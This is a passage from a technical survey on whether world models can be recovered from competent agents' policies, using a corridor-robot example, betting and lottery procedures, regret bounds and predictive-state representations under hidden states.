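Bets avoid this problem because they compare the probabilities of success and failure for the same move, which must add up to one. A one-step goal instead compares the right and left moves for the same outcome, and both may be likely or both unlikely. Even a bet on a single attempt, which shows only whether p is above or below one half, has a depth of three. Estimating p more precisely takes more attempts and therefore more depth. Like one-step goals, goals such as "eventually be in cell 5" have a depth of one, but they don't help because a competent robot achieves them with certainty whatever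 the probabilities are.

Richens and colleagues conclude that no procedure can even partially determine the transition probabilities from a short-sighted agent's policy. This holds for each probability taken alone, but the policy still rules out many combinations of probabilities. For example, if the robot goes right from cell 3 whenever it wants to be in cell 4, left cannot be the better choice for getting there.

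### How much a single goal reveals

The recovery theorem also needs an agent that accepts new goals on request. Most agents in reinforcement learning maximise one fixed reward. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, prove that an optimal policy for one reward carries exactly (number of states) × log₂(number of actions) bits about the environment, which is the source of the LessWrong post's figure of 46 bits. Their theorem assumes that the reward depends only on the state and is not the same in every state. It also assumes that the policy is deterministic and has no memory, so it assigns one action to each state.

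The corridor has five cells and two actions, so there are 2⁵ = 32 such policies. Suppose an observer initially considers every possible table of transition probabilities equally likely. If the best policy in some world goes right from cell 3, swapping the effects of the two actions in that cell gives an equally likely world whose best policy goes left there and is otherwise the same. Repeated swaps of this kind match the worlds that favour any policy with the worlds that favour any other, so each policy is best in 1/32 of the possible worlds. Ties require exact coincidences between probabilities, so they have probability zero. Learning which policy is optimal therefore narrows the possibilities by a factor of 32, which is 5 bits of information.

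With 20 states and 5 actions, the same calculation gives the LessWrong post's 46 bits. The environment has 2,000 transition probabilities but only 1,900 free parameters, because the probabilities of each action's 20 outcomes in a given state must add up to one. The policy therefore supplies about a fortieth of a bit per parameter. The agent is already optimal, so no improvement in it can change this. Harwood and colleagues show that the gain is still 46 bits under any prior that treats the actions alike, and that the expected gain under any other prior is at most 46 bits, because there are only 5²⁰ policies to tell apart.

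The result holds whether the agent adds up its reward over a fixed period, discounts it or averages it over time. It also holds for an agent that cares only about the reward on the next step, if that agent might start in any state. Such an agent is as short-sighted as the one in Richens and colleagues' second theorem, yet its policy still carries the full 46 bits. Those bits all come from comparisons between actions, and together they do not guarantee a limit on any single probability.

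An agent that accepts bets can reveal far more. If the evaluator offers bets on 50 attempts, each transition has 51 possible switching points, which can carry up to 5.7 bits, or up to about 11,000 bits over 2,000 transitions. Harwood and colleagues prefer reward maximisation because, they say, the bets feel unnatural as goals. But an agent that maximises one reward never has to compare a move's chance of success with its chance of failure, and the evaluator needs that comparison to estimate p.

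### Two alternatives are enough

The bets can at least be simple. Cifuentes defines a goal's width as the number of alternatives it joins with "or", and proves that bets between two unbroken runs, which have a width of 2, are enough. The original bet on ten attempts has a width of 1,024.

A run of r successes has probability pʳ, and a run of s failures has probability (1 − p)ˢ. The robot's choice between them shows whether r/s is above or below log(1 − p)/log p. When p is 0.3, this ratio is 0.296, so a flawless robot prefers 29 successes to 100 failures, but 100 failures to 30 successes. From these two choices, the evaluator can conclude that the ratio lies between 0.29 and 0.30, and that p lies between 0.297 and 0.302.

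The proof quantifies this for runs of up to n attempts (n here is not the goal depth). The bets determine the ratio to within 1/n. When p is small, the uncertainty in p is larger than the uncertainty in the ratio by a factor of about log n, so the error in p is of order (log n)/n. If the robot would rather bet on n failures than on one success, p is no larger than that order, and the evaluator records 0.

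Cifuentes presents the theorem as an improvement in both accuracy and simplicity, but the gain in accuracy is modest for runs of ordinary length. For a flawless agent and runs of 100, the proven error bound is 2 log(n + 1)/n, or 0.09, much looser than the interval just calculated. The original bets already determine p to within 1/100 for such an agent.

By Cifuentes's formulas, the corridor has roughly 2⁴²⁰ goals with a depth of 21 and a width of 2, compared with roughly 2 to the power of 2²¹⁰ without the limit on width, a number with more than 10⁶² digits. The proof uses only a tiny part of even the smaller set, because the number of bets it needs for one transition is proportional to n.

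### Competence in the true environment

The competence premise concerns success in the true environment. If the agent is wrong about that environment, so is the recovered model. A robot that takes p to be 0.7 when it is 0.3 will switch at seven successes in ten, and the evaluator will record 0.65. The robot's answers are consistent with one another, so only a comparison with the actual corridor would reveal the error.

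The bets also require a little memory. Suppose the robot starts in cell 3 and its action depends only on the goal and the current cell. If it opens with a left move, it will go left every time it is in cell 3 and never attempt the right move, so it can win only by opening with a right move. If it does so at every threshold, the estimate is 0, whatever the true probability.

The theorem also requires the agent to know its world in advance. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, meaning that an agent can act well by looking at its surroundings instead of predicting them. Richens and colleagues present their theorem as an answer to this view, but it applies only when the agent has to commit before it can look. A robot that knew nothing about p could try the right move a few hundred times, count the successes and bet almost perfectly afterwards. The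 theorem's bets don't allow this, because the agent's first action counts as its answer. Richens and colleagues suggest that animals may have faced tasks without second chances because a mistake could kill them. Where mistakes do little harm, an agent that learns quickly can be very capable and still fail the competence premise.

Low regret on every goal is also hard to sustain. *World Models in Pieces* proves that a deterministic agent without memory, if it is less than optimal, exceeds any regret limit below 1 on some goal, though that goal may be very deep. For example, a robot that jumps from the left end of the corridor, with a 0.6 chance of success, when the right end offers 0.9 has a regret of one third. If the goal is ten successful jumps in a row with a single try at each, its chance of success is (2/3)¹⁰ of the best achievable, or less than 2%. The recovery theorem still holds because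 it needs a limit only up to a fixed depth. But deeper goals, which make the estimate more accurate, also make it less plausible that a real agent stays within the limit on all of them.

### Whether the competence premise assumes the conclusion

The theorem may not prove very much. The only hard part of a bet is judging whether p is high or low, so assuming that the agent bets well already assumes that it has information about p. The procedure only extracts that information. Harwood and colleagues come close to making this objection when they describe success at these goals as equivalent to modelling the individual transition probabilities, though they accept the assumption as valid.

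Richens and colleagues reply in part that the proof requires much less than competence at every goal. For each transition, a small set of simple bets, about one per threshold, is enough. An agent might become good at such tasks without anyone intending it to learn a model, and the resulting information would in principle support many other tasks. They also argue that assuming competence is more defensible than assuming a world model, because competence can be measured.

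The small set of goals makes the premise easier to satisfy, but it doesn't answer the circularity objection and, if anything, strengthens it. Being competent at these ten bets amounts to knowing roughly how often the right move works, whereas being competent at every goal of depth 21, though implausible, at least sounds like a description of a capable agent.

The appeal to measurement is stronger than it first looks. For the original bets, the evaluator can calculate regret from the win rate alone, even though regret depends on the best achievable chance, which depends on p. The chances of the two sides add up to one, so a robot that always gets back to cell 3 and wins 62% of the time must be on the better side, and one that wins 38% of the time must be on the worse. The method in *World Models in Pieces*, which certifies an agent's competence one transition at a time, does need the true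 probability, or a good estimate of it, as an input.

But an evaluator who runs the bets often enough to measure a win rate has also seen the right move succeed and fail many times, and can find p by counting. Checking the premise therefore already gives the number that the recovery was meant to produce. The procedure is useful for learning about the world only if the evaluator is willing to infer from the agent's success at other tasks that it would be competent at untested bets, and the theorem does not justify that inference.

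Recovery is more useful for learning about the agent, since counting transitions only measures the environment. *World Models in Pieces* tests this use in a maze of 625 cells, with an agent that plans routes on a map it has learned from limited experience. A transition passes certification only if its true probability lies in the range that the agent's answers allow. When the researchers put a key and a door at transitions that had passed, the agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door. When they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed, it wandered and often got stuck in loops. This behaviour is better evidence than the low recovery errors that the researchers also report for certified transitions, because the certification rule is partly what keeps those errors low.

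The objection therefore only slightly weakens the recovery procedure as a test of what an agent's policy contains. It does more to weaken the broader claim that general agents must have world models, because that claim defines "general" to include the bets. Ordinary tasks may require much less, as the 46 bits from a single reward suggest. Nayebi makes the underlying point that no theorem of this type can guarantee that an agent draws distinctions its goals never test.

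## Agents that choose at random and agents that are good only on average

In the original recovery proof, if a robot's first move is to the right, "at most k successes" must be the better side of the bet, or nearly so. This inference relies on Richens and colleagues' assumption that the agent is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same answer to the same bet. Nayebi points out that randomised policies are common in modern reinforcement learning, including in widely used methods such as PPO and Dreamer. A single answer from an agent with a randomised policy may be one it gives only one time in ten.

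In the bets on ten attempts with p = 0.3, at a threshold of 0, "at most k" has a chance of 0.028 and "more than k" has a chance of 0.972. If regret can be at most 0.1, a deterministic robot has to open left, but a robot that randomises can open right about one time in ten. The original procedure stops at the first right move, so if that happens at threshold 0, it records a probability of 0. It can also stop too early at thresholds 1 and 2, and the chance that it does so at one of the three thresholds is 42% in the worst case. More attempts make this worse. With 100 attempts, there are 30 thresholds below the switching point. If the robot opens right with probability 0.1 at each of them, the procedure will stop within the first seven more than half the time, and the estimate will then be below 0.06.

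### Which opening move is more likely

Cifuentes recovers p from such an agent by comparing the probabilities of its two opening moves. The evaluator finds the highest threshold, x, at which the agent is at least as likely to open left as right, and estimates p as x/m.

The two sides' chances of winning add up to one, so a robot that picks the better side no more than half the time wins no more than half the time. If the better side's chance is F, this exceeds the robot's regret limit when (1 − δ)F is more than one half. The robot must therefore favour the better side whenever F is above 1/(2(1 − δ)), which is 0.625 for δ = 0.2. In the bets on ten attempts, it must favour left at thresholds 0 and 1 and right from 3 onwards. It can lean either way only at threshold 2, where the better side's chance is 0.617.

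It follows that P(X > x) and P(X ≤ x + 1) are both at least (1 − 2δ)/(2 − 2δ), so x cannot lie far out in either tail of the distribution. Cifuentes's proof turns this into an error bound with Bernstein's inequality, which makes use of the fact that the tails of a binomial distribution shrink very fast:

|x/m − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p)L/m) + 2L/(3m) + 1/m, where L = log(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ))

The logarithm is natural. For p = 0.3 and m = 100 attempts, the bound is about 0.08 at δ = 0.2 and 0.13 at δ = 0.45. It shrinks like 1/√m as m grows.

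These errors are larger than those for deterministic agents, which Cifuentes finds natural because randomised methods often require less understanding. For instance, the randomised Miller–Rabin test for prime numbers relies on elementary facts about remainders, while the deterministic AKS test needs much deeper algebra. But when regret is small, most of the gap comes from the choice of inequality. The limit (1 − 2δ)/(2 − 2δ) is the one in the original proof with 2δ in place of δ, so Chebyshev's inequality gives the original error bound with the same replacement, provided the evaluator uses (x + 1)/m as the estimate. Randomising therefore loosens the error bound no more than doubling the agent's regret would. For p = 0.3 and 100 attempts, the bounds compare as follows.

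| Regret δ | Deterministic agent, Chebyshev | Randomising agent, Chebyshev | Randomising agent, Bernstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.046 | 0.046 | 0.069 |
| 0.2 | 0.051 | 0.059 | 0.081 |
| 0.45 | 0.062 | 0.145 | 0.126 |
| 0.49 | 0.064 | 0.324 | 0.165 |

Bernstein's inequality gives a tighter bound only when regret is above about 0.42. The actual errors are smaller than either bound for randomising agents. A direct calculation shows that x must be between 27 and 30 when δ is 0.2, and between 23 and 35 when δ is 0.45.

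### Why regret must stay below one half

The theorem requires δ to be less than one half to rule out the uninformative agent mentioned earlier, which picks each side of every bet with equal probability. If this agent then plays its chosen side perfectly, it wins half the time at every threshold, so its regret is never more than one half.

No other kind of goal would remove the requirement, which Cifuentes attributes to the proof's reliance on either-or goals. Suppose that at the start of each task the robot tosses a coin to decide whether to act optimally for a corridor where p is 0.3 or for one where p is 0.7. Whichever corridor it is really in, it acts optimally for that corridor half the time, so it achieves at least half the best possible success rate on every goal of any kind. The same policy therefore has a regret of at most one half in both corridors, and no procedure given only the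 policy can determine which corridor is the real one. A robot allowed a regret of 0.9 could choose at random among ten candidate corridors in the same way.

A deterministic agent cannot hedge like this on the recovery bets, because its first move commits it to one side. The original theorem therefore still gives useful estimates at a regret of 0.9.

### Regret as the price of a wrong choice

Both theorems so far depend on how the agent does on its worst goal, so one bad answer can ruin the estimate. Suppose the robot bets perfectly about 100 attempts with p = 0.3, except that it always opens left at threshold 70. The highest threshold at which it favours left is then 70, and the estimate is 0.7. This robot doesn't contradict the theorem, because its regret at that threshold is almost 1, which violates the premise. But real agents do fail on some goals, so a result that tolerates a few failures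 would be useful.

Nayebi obtains one by working out what each wrong choice costs. Let w be the probability that the robot picks the worse side, and let the margin d be the distance between the better side's chance and one half. The two sides' chances then differ by 2d, and the best achievable chance is ½ + d. The robot's regret is therefore

δ = w × 4d/(1 + 2d)

With a margin of 0.25, the sides have chances of 0.75 and 0.25, and the factor multiplying w is two thirds. A regret of 0.1 then means that the robot chooses wrongly with probability 0.15. It wins 0.85 × 0.75 + 0.15 × 0.25 = 0.675 of the time, which is indeed 90% of 0.75. When the margin is only 0.05, the factor falls to 0.18, and a robot with the same regret could choose wrongly 55% of the time. Low regret therefore reveals a lot about the robot's choices on lopsided bets and almost nothing on close ones. (A robot can also lose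 by playing badly after its opening move. That adds to its regret, so in practice the formula gives an upper limit on w.)

### Adding up the choice probabilities

An optimal robot switches from left to right at the median, so the number of thresholds at which it opens left equals the median. For a robot that randomises, Nayebi replaces this count with its expected value, the sum of the probabilities of opening left over all thresholds from 0 to m. Subtracting one half and dividing by m gives the estimate of p, which is set to 0 if it is negative and to 1 if it is above 1. The robot's failure at threshold 70 now has little effect on the estimate, because one threshold can change the sum by at most 1 and the estimate by at most 0.01.

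The error in the sum is at most the total of the wrong-choice probabilities. To limit that total, the proof splits the thresholds by whether their margin is below a cutoff γ, chosen between 0 and one half. The proof allows any choice at thresholds below the cutoff, but these all lie within t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)) standard deviations of the mean, so their share shrinks like 1/√m. At the other thresholds, the wrong-choice probability is at most the regret divided by c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ).

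Nayebi's Theorem 1, which appeared at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in August 2026, averages this over the whole environment. It assumes only that the agent's regret, averaged with equal weight over all transitions and thresholds, is at most δ̄. The error of the recovered model, averaged over all transitions, is then at most

t/√m + δ̄/c + a term of order 1/m

With an average regret of 0.01, 10,000 attempts and a cutoff of 0.25, the average error is at most about 0.03. A guarantee of this kind is needed to explain the experiment by Richens and colleagues, in which agents failed completely on some goals but still yielded accurate models on average. This guarantee doesn't strictly cover that experiment, though, because the experiment used bets on unbroken runs.

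The regret term does not shrink with more attempts. A cutoff closer to one half brings c closer to 1, but the bound never falls below δ̄. This is a weakness of the estimator itself. A robot that picks the worse side of every bet one time in ten has a regret of at most 0.1. If p is 0.3, it opens left too seldom at 30% of the thresholds and too often at the other 70%, and with many attempts the estimate settles at 0.34. If p is 0.01, the estimate settles near 0.11. Finding the threshold where the robot's more likely choice changes would give almost exactly the right answer in both cases.

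So the sum handles a few large failures well but many small ones badly, and the crossing point does the reverse. An evaluator could instead count the thresholds at which left is more likely than right, though neither paper proposes this. The count is exact for the robot that errs one time in ten and off by only one for the robot that fails at threshold 70. However, its guarantee on average is weaker, because a threshold adds a full error of one to the count as soon as the robot gives the wrong side slightly more than half its probability. This doubles the regret term in the bound.

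All of these estimators use the exact probabilities of the opening moves. If the evaluator can only watch the robot's moves, the sum is the easiest to approximate, because a single run at each threshold gives a count of left moves with the right expected value. For the robot that errs one time in ten, with 100 attempts, the random error in the estimate is about 0.03. To find the crossing point, the evaluator needs enough runs at each threshold to tell which move is more likely, and telling 51% from 49% takes about ten thousand runs.

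The assumption that an agent is good on average is also easier to check. If the evaluator can measure regret on single goals, a random sample of 1,000 goals gives the average regret to within about 0.04, with 95% confidence. No sample can establish a worst-case limit, because the agent may fail on a goal outside the sample.

### What a good average can hide

An agent can have low average regret without knowing anything about its environment. Suppose a robot always chooses "at most k", for every transition and threshold. In an environment with 20 states, the average transition probability is 1/20. Over m attempts at a transition with probability p, the robot is wrong only at thresholds below about mp, which make up a share p of all thresholds. When m is large, its average regret is therefore at most about 5%. The recovered model gives every transition a probability of 0, so its average error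 is also 5%, which is consistent with the theorem. In the maze of 625 cells described earlier, the same policy would have an average regret of about 0.16%.

Nayebi addresses this problem in the results for hidden states by excluding tests on which one answer is almost always correct. The theorem for fully observed environments has no such condition, so an evaluator who relies on this theorem should compare the agent's average regret with that of a robot that always gives the same answer.

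An agent can have a very low average regret and still fail completely on one transition. If the robot in the environment with 20 states and 5 actions bets perfectly on all 2,000 transitions except one, a door that it treats as always opening when it never does, its average regret is about 0.0005. Nayebi's proof first bounds the error for each transition by the regret averaged over that transition's own thresholds, so an evaluator who measures the robot's regret on bets about the door can bound its error there. Someone who knows only that the overall average is 0.01 can conclude that at most one transition in ten has an average regret above 0.1, but cannot tell which ones.

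An agent can ignore a rare event and still have low average regret, even when the average is taken over a single transition's thresholds. Suppose a loose floorboard throws the robot into cell 1 on one in a thousand moves to the right, and the robot bets as if this never happens. In bets on 5,000 attempts, it is wrong only at the five lowest of the 5,001 thresholds, so its average regret on this transition is at most 0.001. Betting on more attempts doesn't make the error easier to detect, because the share of thresholds at which the robot is wrong stays about the same.

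A worst-case limit does force the robot to take the floorboard into account. In 5,000 attempts, the chance of at least one accident is 0.993, so a robot whose regret never exceeds 0.2 must favour "more than 0". Cifuentes's procedure would then estimate the probability at between 0.0006 and 0.001. An evaluator worried about a particular accident can check the robot's bet at threshold 0, with enough attempts to make at least one accident likely, instead of requiring low regret everywhere.

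## What can be recovered when the agent sees only part of the world

So far, the corridor robot has always known which cell it was in. Richens and colleagues left open what an agent without that knowledge would have to learn about the hidden part of its world. Two later answers differ, but both are right because they set the agent different goals. Cifuentes proves that an evaluator can still recover the hidden transition probabilities, while Nayebi argues that low regret is not enough to recover them without further assumptions.

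### Two boxes that no observer could tell apart

Imagine two closed boxes, A and B, each with a lamp, two buttons that do the same thing, and a hidden switch that can be up or down. In box A, pressing a button sets the switch to up or down with equal probability, and the lamp then shows red for up and green for down. In box B, pressing a button always flips the switch, but the lamp shows red or green at random, regardless of the switch's position.

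In both boxes, every press gives red or green with equal probability, independently of all earlier presses, so the colours can't show which box it is, however many times someone presses the buttons. Yet the transition functions differ. When the switch is up, a press moves it down with probability 0.5 in box A and 1 in box B.

An evaluator therefore has to choose between recovering the hidden transition function and recovering the *predictive state*, which is the list of probabilities of future observations under each sequence of actions, given the history so far. The boxes have the same predictive state, and an agent can learn it from experience. *AI in a vat* (2025) shows that although many models can generate the same observations, the smallest one that predicts them is unique except for the names of its states. For both boxes, this smallest model has a single state in which red and green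 are equally likely.

The probability of reaching a hidden state can sometimes be calculated from the probability of a sensor reading, though not in the case of the lamp. If the corridor robot's sensor returns an error message one time in five and the correct cell number otherwise, a robot that has just read 3 and moves right will read 4 with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Anyone who knows how often the sensor fails, and that the cell numbers are never wrong, can divide by 0.8 to recover the 0.9.

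### Predictive states

Singh, James and Rudary (2012) set out the standard theory of predictive states in *Predictive State Representations*. They define a *test* as a sequence of actions paired with a sequence of observations. The prediction for a test is the probability of getting those observations if the agent takes those actions.

A robot that has read 3, moved right and received an error message is in cell 4 with probability 0.9 and still in cell 3 with probability 0.1. If it now moves left, it ends up in cell 3 with probability 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58. The sensor works with probability 0.8, so the prediction for "move left, read 3" is 0.58 × 0.8 = 0.464. We used the hidden cells to calculate this number, but the prediction is only about what the robot can do and see.

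Singh and colleagues arrange all such predictions in an infinite table, with a row for each history and a column for each test. Often the columns for a few tests, which they call *core tests*, determine all the others through fixed weighted sums. The predictions for the core tests then completely summarise the history. An environment with k hidden states needs at most k core tests. The corridor with the unreliable sensor needs five, while each box needs only one, although its switch has two positions. Some processes have only three core tests, yet no model with a finite number of hidden states can reproduce them.

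The full predictive state covers every possible sequence of actions, including ones the agent would never choose. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, give an example in which an agent can either toss a hidden coin or hold it still, and gets an unreliable reading of the coin after each action. If readings are right four times in five, one reading of heads after a toss makes heads 80% likely. A second reading of heads, after holding the coin, raises this to 94%, and a third to 98.5%. Every further reading of heads produces a new predictive state, so there are infinitely many. But a controller that never holds the coin more than twice in a row meets at most seven of them. A small model is enough to predict what this controller will see, but it may be useless for predicting what ten holds in a row would show. An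 evaluator who wants a model of the environment therefore has to ask about actions outside the agent's routine, and even an agent that is excellent within that routine may answer wrongly.

### Bets on hidden states

Cifuentes keeps the original bets, but the robot can no longer see which cell it is in. The goals still refer to the true cells, as in "open with a left move, then make m right moves from cell 3, of which more than k reach cell 4". Theorem 3 states that the recovery result for randomising agents still holds. The evaluator uses the same procedure and gets the same error bound, again provided that regret stays below one half.

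The proof shows that blindness doesn't reduce the best achievable chance of winning these bets. After its opening move, a robot with a dead sensor can choose every move at random. The corridor is finite and the robot can reach every cell from every other, so it will keep moving right from cell 3 without knowing it. The number of successes in the first m attempts therefore has the same binomial distribution as before, and perfect sight wouldn't improve it.

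Nayebi's theorem on agents that are good only on average uses the same fact about the two sides' chances and nothing else about what the agent sees, so it should extend to these bets too. Neither paper combines the two arguments, however.

Random movement matters here because the original proof uses a deterministic agent that picks its move from the current state alone, and there may be no equivalent agent when states look alike. Cifuentes gives an example with two states that produce the same observation, where reaching a third state takes one action in the first and a different action in the second. A deterministic agent that reacts only to its current observation repeats one action forever and never arrives, while an agent that acts at random arrives with probability 1.

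Cifuentes calls the theorem somewhat counterintuitive, since it applies even when all states look the same. The two boxes illustrate the difficulty. Suppose an agent bets on whether at most seven of ten presses made with the switch up will move the switch down. "At most seven" wins with probability 0.945 in box A and never wins in box B. An agent that has learned about its box only from the lamp must treat the two boxes alike. Whatever probability it gives to choosing each side, its regret on this bet is at least 0.48 in one of the boxes. With more presses, this minimum approaches one half, so for any fixed regret limit below one half, there are bets on which such an agent exceeds the limit in at least one box.

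An agent can thus satisfy the theorem's premise in both boxes only if it has another source of information about the switch. Training could provide one if it takes place in a simulator that has access to the switch and rewards the agent for winning its bets. The reward then serves as an extra observation during training, and the theorem is unsurprising because the agent has learned about the hidden state from its rewards. Without such a source, the agent cannot satisfy the premise in the environments where the conclusion would be most remarkable.

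Cifuentes also points out that an agent can achieve a goal about hidden states without knowing it. A robot with a dead sensor that keeps moving right will eventually reach cell 5, and its next move takes it back to the middle with probability 0.9. The robot cannot tell whether it made the jump, so only an evaluator with access to the true cells can score the attempt.

The result also depends on there being no time limit. A robot that wanders at random through the ordinary corridor tries to move right from cell 3 about once every six steps, while one that can see its position needs only two and a half steps per attempt. With a time limit, the best achievable chance would depend not only on p but also on how quickly the robot could find cell 3 again, and so on the sensor and the rest of the corridor. Cifuentes warns that the theorem might then be false.

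The evaluator can instead set goals about observations. With a dead sensor, the evaluator learns nothing about the corridor from such goals, since every policy produces the same readings. Cifuentes leaves open which transitions an evaluator could recover in general. The old method still works for some sensors. With the sensor that fails one time in five, the evaluator can count an attempt whenever the robot reads 3 and moves right, and a success whenever the next reading is 4. Every attempt has the same 0.72 chance of success, so the evaluator can recover 0.72 from the bets and divide it by the sensor's reliability, 0.8, to get 0.9. But if the sensor returned the same reading for cells 4 and 5, a robot that had kept track of its position could choose which of the two cells to attempt the move from. The estimate would then go wrong in the same way as it did with the evaluator's coarse map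 earlier.

### Bets on future observations

Nayebi makes the predictive state the target and sets goals that refer only to observations. The evaluator gives the agent a history, a fixed sequence of actions and a set of outcomes, such as "read cell 3 at least once in the next four steps". The agent responds with what Nayebi calls a *report bit*, which has no effect on the environment. It reports L if it bets that one of these outcomes will occur and R if it bets that none will. The environment then carries out the actions, and the agent wins if its bet was right. The bets are even, meaning that the agent wins the same thing whichever side it takes.

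Nayebi's Theorem 2 uses the relation between regret and wrong choices from the previous section. An agent with low average regret must report correctly on most bets with a large margin, those where the outcome's probability is far from one half. If the average regret is 0.02 and half of the bets have a margin of at least 0.25, the agent reports wrongly on those bets at most 6% of the time.

Nayebi also assumes that each report is clearly right on some minimum share of the bets, so that an agent can't do well by always giving the same report. If that share is a quarter and "clearly" again means a margin of 0.25, an agent that always reports L has an average regret of at least 0.17.

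So low regret requires an agent to predict correctly which way an uncertain event will probably go, but it doesn't determine the probabilities. Nayebi proves this in Proposition 1 with an environment that amounts to a coin in a closed box. The coin shows heads with probability r, which is more than one half. Whatever the agent does first, the box opens and stays open, and the agent sees the same face from then on. Any event the agent could bet on is therefore certain, impossible, or equivalent to heads or to tails. The best report is the same for every r above one half, so an agent that is perfect when r is 0.6 gives the same reports as one that is perfect when r is 0.9, and no number of even bets can distinguish the two.

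The counterexample works because there is only one toss. If the agent could toss the coin repeatedly, the evaluator could offer an even bet on "at most six heads in ten tosses" and raise the threshold until the agent changed sides, as in the corridor. Even bets can therefore reveal probabilities when a situation repeats and the evaluator knows that the repetitions are independent and alike, but not in general.

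### Replacing repeated attempts with lotteries

Nayebi measures a probability without repeated attempts by having the agent compare it with a known one. The agent can either bet on the outcome or take a ticket in an independent lottery that wins with probability λ. An optimal agent that takes the outcome's probability r to be 0.6 will bet on the outcome if the lottery has a 55% chance of winning, and take the ticket if it has a 65% chance.

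Nayebi spaces the odds of the K lotteries evenly. With ten lotteries, the chances of winning are 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%. The estimate is the agent's probability of choosing the outcome over the lottery, averaged over all K lotteries. If the outcome's probability r is 0.6, a perfect agent prefers the outcome to six of the ten lotteries, so the estimate is 0.6. If r is 0.9, it prefers the outcome to nine of them, so the estimate is 0.9.

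Nayebi's Theorem 3 states that if the agent's regret, averaged over histories, tests and lotteries, is at most δ̄, then the mean squared error of the estimates is at most

2δ̄ + 1/(4K²)

With ten lotteries and no regret, the mean squared error is at most 1/400, so the root-mean-square error is at most 0.05. The theorem gives these limits on the root-mean-square error in other cases:

| Lotteries K | δ̄ = 0 | δ̄ = 0.001 | δ̄ = 0.01 | δ̄ = 0.1 |
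|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.502 | 0.520 | 0.671 |
| 10 | 0.050 | 0.067 | 0.150 | 0.450 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.045 | 0.142 | 0.447 |

A single lottery has a 50% chance of winning, so it shows only whether the probability is above or below one half. Using a hundred lotteries instead of ten makes the estimate much more precise if the agent is flawless, but hardly improves it if the agent's average regret is 0.01.

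An agent can have a small regret and still make a sizeable error in its estimate, because it loses little by choosing wrongly near the switching point. An agent whose estimate is too high by an amount e chooses wrongly only for lotteries in a band of width e. Its average loss within that band is e/2, so its average loss over all the lotteries is about e²/2. For example, an agent that takes r to be 0.7 when it is 0.6 has an average regret of less than 1% over ten lotteries. An evaluator who needs an agent's probabilities to within a few percentage points therefore has to find an agent that almost never bets badly.

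The lotteries would be just as useful in a world without hidden states. A robot's choices between "move right from cell 3 and be in cell 4" and each of ten lotteries reveal p to within 0.05, even if the robot never looks more than one step ahead. This doesn't contradict Richens and colleagues' theorem that a short-sighted agent's policy puts no bounds on any single transition probability. The one-step goals in that theorem make the agent compare two unknown probabilities, while a lottery lets it compare an unknown probability with a known one.

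### From single predictions to a working model

Lottery bets recover one prediction at a time, for one history and one test. In the corridor, with two actions and six possible readings, there are 248,832 five-step tests. Nayebi considers generality the method's main advantage, because the method assumes nothing about how the environment changes over time and so might suit advanced AI agents in open-ended settings. But an evaluator who wants to simulate the environment needs something more compact than a list of separate predictions.

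Theorem 4 uses core tests. For each pair of an action and an observation, such as "move right, read 4", a fixed matrix converts the current core predictions into the probability of making that observation and then passing each core test. Dividing these probabilities by the probability of the observation gives the core predictions for the longer history. With all the matrices, one can predict observation sequences of any length.

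To find the matrices, the evaluator first recovers the core predictions for as many histories as there are core tests. The histories must be chosen so that their lists of predictions are linearly independent. For each of these histories, the evaluator then recovers the predictions for every core test preceded by each action and observation. The matrices can then be computed with ordinary linear algebra. The corridor with the unreliable sensor has five core tests and twelve pairs of actions and readings, so the evaluator needs predictions for 65 tests after each of five histories, or 325 predictions in total. This is far fewer than the quarter of a million above.

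The assumption that such matrices exist is mild, since every environment with finitely many hidden states satisfies it, but the accuracy requirement is demanding. Finding the matrices means inverting a table of estimated predictions, which can greatly magnify small errors, and Nayebi's guarantee applies only if the errors in the estimates are small enough. For one reasonable set of core tests in the corridor, reaching that accuracy takes about 70 lotteries per prediction even when the robot is flawless. If the robot isn't flawless, its average regret must be below 0.003%, however many lotteries the evaluator uses. The bound is probably pessimistic, but it is this strict even for a corridor with only five cells. Nayebi expects the theorem's conditions to hold in practice only in deployments that are restricted to a limited set of workflows and that an evaluator can reset.

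Even perfect matrices wouldn't reveal the hidden transition function. Boxes A and B have the same ones.

### What the agent has to remember

When states are hidden, the latest observation often isn't enough to predict the next one. Suppose two robots each read 3, moved, and then received an error message. The first moved right and the second moved left. If both now move right, the first will read 5 with probability 0.65, while the second can't read 5. A robot that remembers only the latest observation has to make the same bet in both situations. Its best policy is to always bet against reading 5, which gives an average regret of 0.23 over the two histories.

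Nayebi's Theorem 5 generalises this. It considers pairs of histories that end in the same observation but call for opposite bets, with a margin of at least γ on each side. "Memory" here means whatever record of the past the agent's choices depend on. If the agent's memory merges the two histories in a share q of these comparisons, its average regret is at least 2γq/(1 + 2γ). With a margin of 0.25, an agent whose average regret is 0.02 can merge at most 6% of them. (What such a memory implies about the system's inner structure is a separate question, to which a later section turns.)

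The theorem does not require an agent to distinguish between histories after which the same bets are best. A robot may forget which of two routes it took to cell 3 if the route does not affect the answer to any question the evaluator asks. The theorem also sets no limit on extra memory, so a robot that stores its whole history satisfies it trivially.

### Whether the report bit is innocent

Nayebi argues that adding a report bit loses no generality, because any agent can commit internally to one of two plans before it acts. In the original theorem, the agent's opening move showed which plan it had chosen. When states are hidden, a report bit is better because it leaves unchanged the history that the evaluator is asking about. If a robot has read 3, moved right and received an error message, opening with a left move changes where it probably is, so its answer concerns a different history.

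However, the device also changes what the agent has to be good at. In the corridor bets, the robot had to make the attempts itself, even if that part was easy. In Nayebi's bets, the environment carries out a fixed list of actions after the report, so the agent only has to predict. This makes it harder to answer the earlier objection that the competence premise assumes the conclusion, because an agent that wins bets about future observations can obviously predict them. The theorems go beyond this by establishing how much prediction a given regret guarantees and proving that even bets are not enough to fix the probabilities.

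Appealing to internal commitment doesn't solve this problem, because a robot can commit itself to a plan without being able to answer questions about how some other list of actions would turn out. Many controllers have no output for reports. An evaluator could add one and train the robot to use it, but the training might teach the robot the predictions that the evaluator was hoping to find. Requiring the report bit doesn't weaken the claim that anything that wins these bets must contain the predictions, but it does weaken the claim that every capable agent must contain them.

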